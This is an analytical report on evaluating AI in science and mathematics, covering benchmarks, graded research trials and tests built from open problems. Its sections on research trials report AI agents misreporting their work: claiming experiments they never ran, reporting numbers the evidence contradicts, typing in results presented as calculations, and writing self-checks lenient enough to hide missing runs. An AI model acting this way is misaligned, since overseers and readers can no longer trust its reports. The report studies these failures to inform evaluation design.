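Results also take much longer to arrive in science than in coding. Hidden tests usually score code in minutes, while the chemists with the failing catalyst waited six weeks for each test, and a clinical trial can take years. A regulator who waits for the trial will learn about a model that its developer has long since replaced. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow more than 30-fold during a three-year trial, though medical ability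 may not improve as quickly.

A good estimate of a model's success rate needs many similar tasks. If a model solves half of 228 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. If it solves five out of ten research problems, its true success rate could be from about 19% to 81%. Running the model again on the same ten problems doesn't help much, because repeated attempts tend to have the same outcome. Famous problems are even less suitable, because each is one of a kind and stops being a fair test once someone publishes the solution.

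Finally, a success rate counts every task equally. This is tolerable for routine bug fixes but can be badly misleading in science, where the value of results varies widely, as it also does for some software. Suppose there are 100 open problems, 99 worth one unit each and one worth 1,000. A model that solves 60 of the small ones scores 60% and produces 60 units of value, while a model that solves five small ones and the big one scores 6% and produces 1,005.

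Fields of science differ in how far they are from coding on each of these points:

| Field | Automatic check | Known answer | Delay | Similar tasks | Spread of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (bug fixes) | Yes, but tests are often flawed | Yes, the human repair | Minutes | Thousands | Fairly even |
| Mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs | For exercises, not for open problems | Minutes for a formal proof, months or more for human readers | Many exercises, but famous problems are one-offs | A few theorems matter most |
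| Computational science | Partly, where there are measurements to compare with | Sometimes | Hours to months | Often many | Uneven |
| Laboratory biology | Rarely | Rarely for new questions | Weeks to years | Many in screening, few in explaining a mechanism | A few findings matter most |
| Clinical medicine | No | No, until the trial ends | Usually years | Few | A few treatments matter most |

The table doesn't show differences within each field. Proving a stated theorem is a lot like a coding task, but no proof checker can grade whether a new theory will be useful to other mathematicians. In computational science, a program can score a predicted protein shape against a measured one. But if a program scores a new material only against a simulation, a model can do well by finding materials that the simulation gets wrong.

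Another reason clinical medicine is furthest from coding is that doctors can't keep trying treatments without risking harm to the patient, and patients also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to treatment. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, and that the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts. A model can try a bug fix eight times without the seven failures hurting anyone.

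Evidence about AI in science will therefore accumulate fastest in mathematics, where results are easiest to check. Someone who counts confirmed results could easily conclude that AI is much better at mathematics than at biology, even if the biology results just haven't been tested by experiment yet.

### What carries over

Setting fixed limits on time and resources carries over well from coding to science. In one part of METR's collection, people have eight hours to work on a machine-learning problem, and the test is whether a model can match their average score. Testers could give people and models the same scientific dataset, with equal limits on time, computing and experiments. Without such limits, it's hard to compare one agent that works for an hour with the thousands of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

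The time a task takes a person is a useful measure for parts of research that people have done before, such as analysing a dataset or repeating a published calculation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to science questions and contest mathematics, and found time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, similar to those for software at the time. But these questions had known answers, and the data were noisier than METR's own data.

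Time horizons work less well as a measure when a task involves seeing and handling things. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Laboratory scientists do a good deal of similar physical work.

The time a task takes people must also predict how hard it is for AI, and sometimes it doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian found that even in software, tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are all roughly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also cite work that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Anyone proposing a time horizon for chemistry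 would first have to check that human time predicts AI success there.

Hidden tests also work in science wherever somebody knows an answer and hasn't published it. In CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein shapes, laboratories hold back structures they have measured until entrants have submitted their predictions. The method needs a steady supply of unpublished answers, and it doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking.

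When nobody has solved a problem, a tester has no known answer to withhold from the AI and grade it against, and no record of how long a person takes to solve it. The tester can still set the budget in advance, record every attempt, and wait for people in the field to judge whether the result is correct and important.

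## What do science benchmarks and graded research tasks show?

The best AI systems now get nearly full marks on several science exams, but specialists usually reject their attempts at a complete piece of research. The tests range from multiple-choice questions to projects that take days. As the tasks become more open-ended, scores fall and grading gets less reliable.

### Questions with one right answer

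GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled people from other fields who could use the web got 34% right on the larger set these questions come from, where guessing would give 25%. A program grades the model by comparing its answers with the answer key. The best models have scored above 90% since late 2025, so the test now barely separates them.

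Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam require a short, exact answer, which an AI model usually checks against the key. The organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which is partly why the best scores were below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025. About a year later, the best models with search tools got roughly half the questions right.

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorts the problems into four tiers. The first three range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. A model can run Python code before submitting a final answer, which a script then checks. Nobody checks the model's reasoning, so a model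 that guesses the right answer from a pattern gets the same credit as one that could prove it.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all of the FrontierMath problems, but many were still faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

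Errors like these can hide progress, because a model that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which the script for one problem was wrong, and five versions of OpenAI's models had solved the problem after all.

Even so, scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in one run. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections can't explain most of this rise, because GPT-5 Pro would have had only 18 of 43, or 42%, even with credit for all 12 Tier 4 problems that Epoch later corrected.

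Contamination is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems, while Epoch holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the held-back ones. That is 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the rest, the opposite of what memorised answers would produce, though the numbers are small. If Epoch still holds back a similar share, GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all of those problems too, because it missed so few overall.

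### Answers that need a marker

OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, has one part with short-answer, olympiad-style questions and another with small research problems. Most scientific questions don't have a single number for an answer, so for each research problem, a scientist wrote a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, worth ten points in total. An AI model marks the answers, and a score of at least seven points counts as a success. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part.

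A rubric for the chemists' failing catalyst might give four points for suggesting that carbon deposits block its surface, four for an experiment that would distinguish deposits from clumped metal particles, and two for a sensible control. The AI judge checks the answer against each item in turn. This is much easier than deciding whether an answer is good science, and two judges are more likely to agree. But an answer that lists every explanation in the textbook gets the first four points without committing to any of them. And if the real cause is something the rubric's author didn't think of, a model that identifies it gets no points for finding it.

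The choice of judge can also change the scores. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, runs AstaBench, a collection of more than 2,400 research problems for agents. When the model that judged its longest tasks went out of service, Ai2 replaced it with a newer one from the same family. The new judge was noticeably stricter about invented results and placeholder code, according to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026). Some of the old scores had evidently included credit for work the agents had not done, and Ai2 had to re-score the earlier agents to keep the comparison fair.

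### From single steps to whole workflows

AstaBench covers four kinds of work: searching the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a whole project from idea to written report. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 58.0%, at an average cost of $3.54 per problem. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at less than half the cost. It led the new models on code and data analysis but was weaker on whole projects, where Opus 4.7 came first. Ai2 notes that a Claude model also judges the whole projects. These models have since had successors, so the scores are probably out of date.

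When AstaBench came out in August 2025, Ai2's best agent completed 60% to 70% of the steps in the benchmark's hardest tasks but got every step right in only 3% of them. These figures are consistent if errors are independent, since an agent that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete ten steps in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. At 95% per step, the probability would be 60%. A modest improvement in per-step reliability can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on whole projects.

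Replication tests have a similar structure, but people already know the result. In ReplicationBench, agents try to reproduce entire astrophysics papers, and Stanford HAI reports that the best models scored under 20%. On PaperArena, a test of research tasks based on scientific papers, the best agent scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. The score on BixBench, which uses real analyses of biological data, was about 17%, but that was for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

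These numbers are probably out of date too. Agents have become far better at reproducing published research over the past two years, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), some of whom build such tests.

### Fifteen problems from working scientists

Unlike a replication, new research has no known answer, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists to say in advance what a successful answer would have to contain. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, all unpublished and all possible for an agent to carry out on a computer. One was to find a faster way of choosing where to measure next in an automated experiment. Another was to work out how much hardware noise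 a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

Each trial went as follows:

1. The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the task that included every condition it would have to meet.
2. It worked with no time limit and with internet access, on a powerful server where the scientist thought one necessary. If it stopped early, the researchers restarted it and told it to check its own work, for up to five rounds.
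3. It handed in a paper, the code behind it, and the logs that recorded what the code had done.
4. GPT-6 Astra judged the submission four times against two rubrics, one for honesty and one for the scientific task. An item passed if at least three of the four judgments were favourable.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from the scientists' instructions, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions. One scientist originally wanted an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires the new method to match the best accuracy of competing methods with at most half as many measurements on at least four of the five, which a judge can check against a log.

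A valid submission had to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist. None of the 135 submissions, 15 from each of nine systems, met all three requirements. The table gives the number out of 15 that passed each one:

| System | Honest: every item | Honest: at least 90% of items | Complete: every item | Scientist's standard: at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
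| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the strict rule that a submission fails if it fails any one item. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. A human team might well fail on records too, but Lee and colleagues did not run the test on people. On the science itself, 83 submissions missed a target that the scientist had set, and the other 52 did not.

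The honesty failures are harder to excuse. On that rubric, 114 submissions failed at least one item, and only ten of them would pass if the rule were relaxed to 90% of items. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had never done. Many submissions had several of these faults. Outright forgery was rare, with two cases in which the agent typed results into the code and presented them as calculations.

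Carelessness probably explains much of this. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program ran them at only one. It then wrote a checker that used the same program's list of runs, so the checker reported 41 out of 41 runs complete and the agent did not catch the four missing ones. The researchers read the records of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent identified a requirement it had missed and wrote up the shortfall without fixing it.

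More time didn't seem to help, since any given system's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. Newer models did better. No submissions from Claude Opus 5 passed 90% of the honesty items, while nine from its successor, Opus 5.5, did.

### How far scientists agreed with the AI judge

Lee and colleagues also gave scientists three of the AI-written papers that followed up their own work, without saying which system had written which. The scientists' comments came to 247 separate criticisms, and the researchers looked at whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the AI judge had reached the same verdict:

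| What the scientist was criticising | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to achieve the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a journal referee would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of criticisms that the whole system caught, which is 78% for weaknesses raised by referees but only 48% for quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper on atomic forces summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it compared the method with several others, even though those comparisons didn't support the paper's argument.

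The 100% agreement in the first row shows that the AI judge rarely misses a failure to reach the goal, but very little about how often it fails good work. The comparison started from criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would also have got 100%. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top scorer. The comparison doesn't show whether Astra is lenient with itself, because the papers the scientists reviewed came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

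A grader can also give the same submission different grades on repeated attempts. Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of 52 sampled submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus was slightly more consistent on individual items, but the overall grade is all-or-nothing, so a change on one item can change it.

A judge that sees only the finished paper is at a much greater disadvantage. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which ten of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed an automated review, and human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims in accepted work. For this reason, the judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) also receives the logs, the files and a sealed answer. With these it can catch an agent that tests its method on artificial data built to suit the method, which would not be visible in the final report.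 However, it is instructed to describe 25 to 40 separate issues in every project, so even an excellent project would receive a long list of faults.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agent wrote a paper on each question, which was then reviewed by the people who had spent months on the same question. In this setup, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the graders know the subject about as well as anyone.

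One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing for experiments. The human authors gave no hints about promising approaches.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The second paper's reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. Both agents had started with ideas much like the authors', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

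The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than devising better experiments. The AI reviewers were somewhat too lenient, typically giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one. The Carnegie Mellon comparison has the same limitation.

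The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken servers and produced complete papers. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. In the same survey, the colleagues estimated a 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

Two projects are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers also had to restart the agent repeatedly because of a software bug. A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Human conference reviews are also inconsistent, and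 when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 from reviewers who were confident in their judgment are some way below borderline.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting of results, but all 15 of Opus 4.8's submissions failed Carnegie Mellon's honesty rubric. The two findings are compatible because the rubric also catches careless mismatches between paper and code, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception. Their main agent also had instructions to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases in which a helper had made up or misrepresented results. Similar instructions might have prevented some of the failures at Carnegie Mellon.

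### Why near-perfect exam scores coexist with poor reports

In the research trials, the agent had to decide for itself whether a test was strong enough, whether a bad result meant that the idea was wrong, and when to stop. It went wrong most often on these decisions. GPQA doesn't test any of them, because the question writer has already decided what counts as an answer and only the chosen letter is scored.

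Agents also tend to be bad at revising their answers when evidence contradicts them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which researchers annotated every step agents took on 619 chemistry tasks, such as working out which substances are in a solution. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They successfully used contradictory evidence to revise an answer only 26% of the time. The study didn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so the figures may be too pessimistic for current systems. A test that scores only final answers would miss this weakness whenever the agent reached the right answer anyway.

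An error can also matter more in a research paper than on an exam. A model that gets 5% of exam answers wrong still scores 95%, but one wrong step out of twenty in a paper can invalidate the conclusion, and the reader doesn't know which step is wrong.

A high score therefore supports a fairly narrow claim. OpenAI can say, based on GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%, that the model finds the right answer to nearly all of a set of very hard, new mathematical problems that people have posed and solved. The score doesn't show that the model could prove those answers, because a script checked only the final result. A score of 58% on AstaBench doesn't mean that an agent can do 58% of a scientist's job, because the score is an average over four kinds of task that Ai2 chose.

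Low scores also need careful interpretation. The agents at Carnegie Mellon scored zero when working alone under a strict rule, but a scientist who read their drafts and sent them back might get something useful from the same agents. That result is also compatible with a model proving a famous theorem, because Lee and colleagues counted every submission, including the failures.

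## Can unsolved problems serve as a test?

Unsolved problems can be a good test of AI if somebody fixes the list of problems in advance and counts every failure. Most of the famous results of 2026 had neither a fixed list nor a full count of failures, so they show that models can solve open problems but not how often.

Open problems are attractive tests because they have no known answer for a model to memorise, which avoids the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, though an old solution sometimes turns out to be in print. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points to a more basic advantage. People ultimately want to know whether AI can advance a field, and an AI that solves an open problem has done so, at least a little, whereas a high exam score is only indirect evidence that it can.

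### Why a list of solved problems is not a score

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao makes a deliberately loose prediction: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. This is hard to disagree with because it doesn't specify the tools, expense, supervision, tasks or success rate. A proof of one famous conjecture shows which task was accomplished, but not the expense, the supervision or the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao as saying in a lecture that year, "Successes are announced and failures are not," so announced proofs alone can't establish the success rate.

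Problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that tracks Erdős problems. At the start of September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom has criticised people for treating the list as a benchmark. He says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit-distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers. A problem may therefore have stayed open for sixty years because it is very hard or because hardly anyone tried it.

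A problem labelled open may already have been solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which an AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open and experts then evaluated its answers, finding 13 successes. Dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were really open.

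A problem's wording can also be unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that this problem was the first from the list that an AI system was recognised as solving by itself, with no earlier solution in print. At the time, the website's version was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, so somebody had to settle on an interpretation before anyone could say that the AI had solved the problem.

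Unsolved problems also have to be graded without an answer key. Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore uses problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a graph with a certain property. Most open problems don't have this form, because solving them requires proving a general statement. The object may also not exist. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable in the form it requires, so a perfect system might score only 60%.

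### First Proof: solved but unpublished

*First Proof* avoids these difficulties by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Publicly available models produced a proof for each question, and two of the proofs were correct.

OpenAI also tried the ten problems with an internal model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but that it no longer believed its proof of the second problem was correct. Altman's count was seven. The model was still in training and solved more problems as the days went by, so the total combines results from several versions. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best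 of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

The second batch was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared online.
2. They tried the problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.
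3. The organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud machines. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.
4. Thirty specialists graded the results without knowing which system had written what. Each solution had two or three referees, who could pass it as essentially flawless or needing minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it.

The four systems produced 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On another two, the best attempt needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. Referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in great detail but the hardest step only briefly.

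The scores of two out of ten and, four months later, seven out of ten are not directly comparable, because the problems were different, the proofs could be longer in the second batch, and nobody formally graded the solutions in the first. The seven also combines the results of four systems, so a user would have to run all four and recognise the correct answers to get that score. On the other hand, the trial in step 2 kept out problems that the models found easy, which makes the seven more impressive.

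First Proof tests only models that the public can use, or software built on them. The organisers can therefore publish everything, but they learn nothing about the unreleased models behind the largest claims. The design also takes a lot of people's time, because every batch needs new problems and, unless the grading changes, another group of specialists to read the answers. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

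### AlphaProof Nexus: nine out of 353

Lean lets researchers test far more problems because a computer checks the proofs. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in Lean, tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems in an open library called Formal Conjectures. It resolved nine, or 2.5%.

But a single problem can account for several of these 353 statements, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes easier and harder variants. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine and found that they came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depended on what Erdős had meant by "density". The agent had settled two of the three parts of the sixth and only a variant of the seventh. The 353 statements were the ones that volunteers and others had already translated into Lean, and nobody had chosen them for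 their importance.

Later comparisons can easily reuse problems selected this way. *h1* (2026) compares a newer theorem prover, also called h1, with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the statements that Nexus had resolved. This is sensible for comparing costs, but it can't show how often either system would solve a fresh problem. On one of the six, all of h1's attempts ran out of time in Lean. h1 therefore has no cost per success for that problem, and the main cost comparison leaves it out, though the success rates include it.

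### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 problems at $300 each

For Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 open Erdős conjectures that he thought were the hardest and most interesting. He required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September 2026.

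A model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must either prove or disprove it in Lean, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false. The attempt ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours. The model has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two out of 68 is 2.9%, but with so few successes the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to show this is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small counts:

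(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of problems, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a model that solved 2 of 68 problems, the formula gives 0.055 ± 0.046, or about 1% to 10%. For a model that solved none, it gives 0% to about 5%.

The two ranges overlap, so this run alone is weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. But Epoch also made extra attempts with Astra, which solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts at these problems in total and all failed, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

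The extra attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. One of the additional three was the first problem on Bloom's website, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* different whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there is such a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

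Astra had also solved this problem in the main run, at a cost of $405. Epoch didn't count that solution because it had measured spending at an older model's prices, and the real prices were about twice as high. The pricing mistake could have raised the score by half, from 2.9% to 4.4%.

The score probably understates what models can do in mathematics, because they must write their proofs in Lean as well as find them. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the disproof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model with a $300 budget would have scored zero even if it had a similar idea.

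### What a solution costs

Epoch's data give three quite different answers to the question of what a solution costs:

| What the figure includes | Calculation | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Only the successful attempts in the main run | None needed | $218 and $247 |
| The whole main run, at $300 per problem | About $20,000 / 2 | About $10,000 |
| Every attempt Epoch made with Astra | Over $220,000 / 5 | At least $44,000 |

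The first row is what a company might announce if it mentioned only its successes. The last row includes 172 failed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Budgeting $44,000 to solve a particular problem would also be unwise, because Astra failed to solve most of these problems even after repeated attempts.

This is the difficulty with the figures OpenAI gave in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) reported that the company put the cost at less than $2,000 each but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in thirty had succeeded, the cost per solution would have been closer to $60,000.

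### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

For its October release, OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted, roughly 4,000. It published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives 9.3%, doesn't measure the model's success rate, because the 372 families exclude any results OpenAI judged too minor to publish.

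That would be wrong, and the error could go in either direction. OpenAI selected the results for significance, so the model may have solved many other problems that the company thought too minor to publish. A family also isn't the same as a problem, since one problem might lead to several families, or one family might answer several problems. Some of the results are only partial solutions, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and some of the unchecked proofs are probably wrong.

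Two hypothetical cases, both consistent with the published totals, show how much this matters. If the model correctly solved 1,200 problems and OpenAI published only the most interesting solutions, the model's success rate would be 30%. If instead the 372 families cover only 250 problems, the solutions to 50 of them have fatal errors, and the model solved nothing else, the rate would be 5%.

It is also unclear how hard the 4,000 problems were. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. A model that writes its own problems could fill the list with ones it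 is likely to solve.

OpenAI said the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Like the $2,000 figure, this appears to leave out the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems had used three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. The real figure may be higher, because failures tend to run longer. In Epoch's main run, Astra's successful attempts stopped early, while nearly all its failures used up the budget.

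The sign error behind the three withdrawn manuscripts invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The fourteen revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and fixed an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is the share where OpenAI found something to fix within days, not the share with errors. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that might be serious.

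OpenAI and specialists have not always agreed on what was significant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his area of number theory and found seven relevant. He is one reader with his own interests, but his count suggests that 722 is a poor measure of how much important mathematics the model produced.

Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could judge how hard the problems were and work out a success rate for each field. They could also see whether the model fails at particular kinds of problem, which would help people decide whether to rely on it.

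Bloom's list offers a partial substitute, because he chose it before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. The model's published solutions therefore cover at most 25% of the list, however many problems it tried. That is still a remarkable change in two months for problems of this quality. But the 25% can't be compared directly with Astra's 2.9%, because the 17 include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

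### What a usable time series would need

To measure progress from year to year, testers need to fix the list of problems in advance, give each model the same budget, report every attempt, and have mathematicians rate the problems for difficulty beforehand. Epoch's test meets the first three conditions but only partly meets the fourth, because Bloom chose hard problems without grading them against each other. Epoch's other collection comes closer, because mathematicians sorted its problems into tiers of significance, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

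Problems have to be rated before they are solved, because they tend to look easier once solved. Without a rating on record, a sceptic can say that any problem AI solves must have been neglected, and an enthusiast can say that it was a great challenge.

A list of open problems also shrinks as people publish solutions. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch plans to compare them only on the problems that remain. Those are likely to be the harder ones, so a better model could score lower than its predecessor. A fair comparison scores both models on the same remaining problems, which works only if the list is long enough to lose some.

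A list of 68 problems is too short to detect small improvements. To distinguish a model that solves 3% of problems from one that solves 6%, a tester would need about 750 problems per model by the usual statistical standards, if each model had its own set. That is more than all the Erdős problems that were open in August. Giving both models the same problems reduces the number needed, but 68 will still reveal only large improvements, such as a rise from 3% to 25%.

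If the price of computing halves, a $300 budget buys twice as many attempts at an idea, and the score may rise even though the model is no better at mathematics. Forecasters should care why the score rose, though customers may not. Testers could therefore record the amount of computing as well as the price.

### Whether such tests harm mathematics

Some mathematicians object to using their open problems to measure AI at all. People who work on a hard problem often develop techniques that matter more than the answer, and students learn to do research by working on easier ones. If a company takes thousands of problems and returns hundreds of barely readable proofs, mathematicians gain answers but may lose much of what they would have learned by finding them. Mathematicians who never asked for the proofs also have to check them. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release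 a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians at a meeting in London on 29 October complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers people could hardly understand, and risked creating an illusion of progress. Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said that the day of the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

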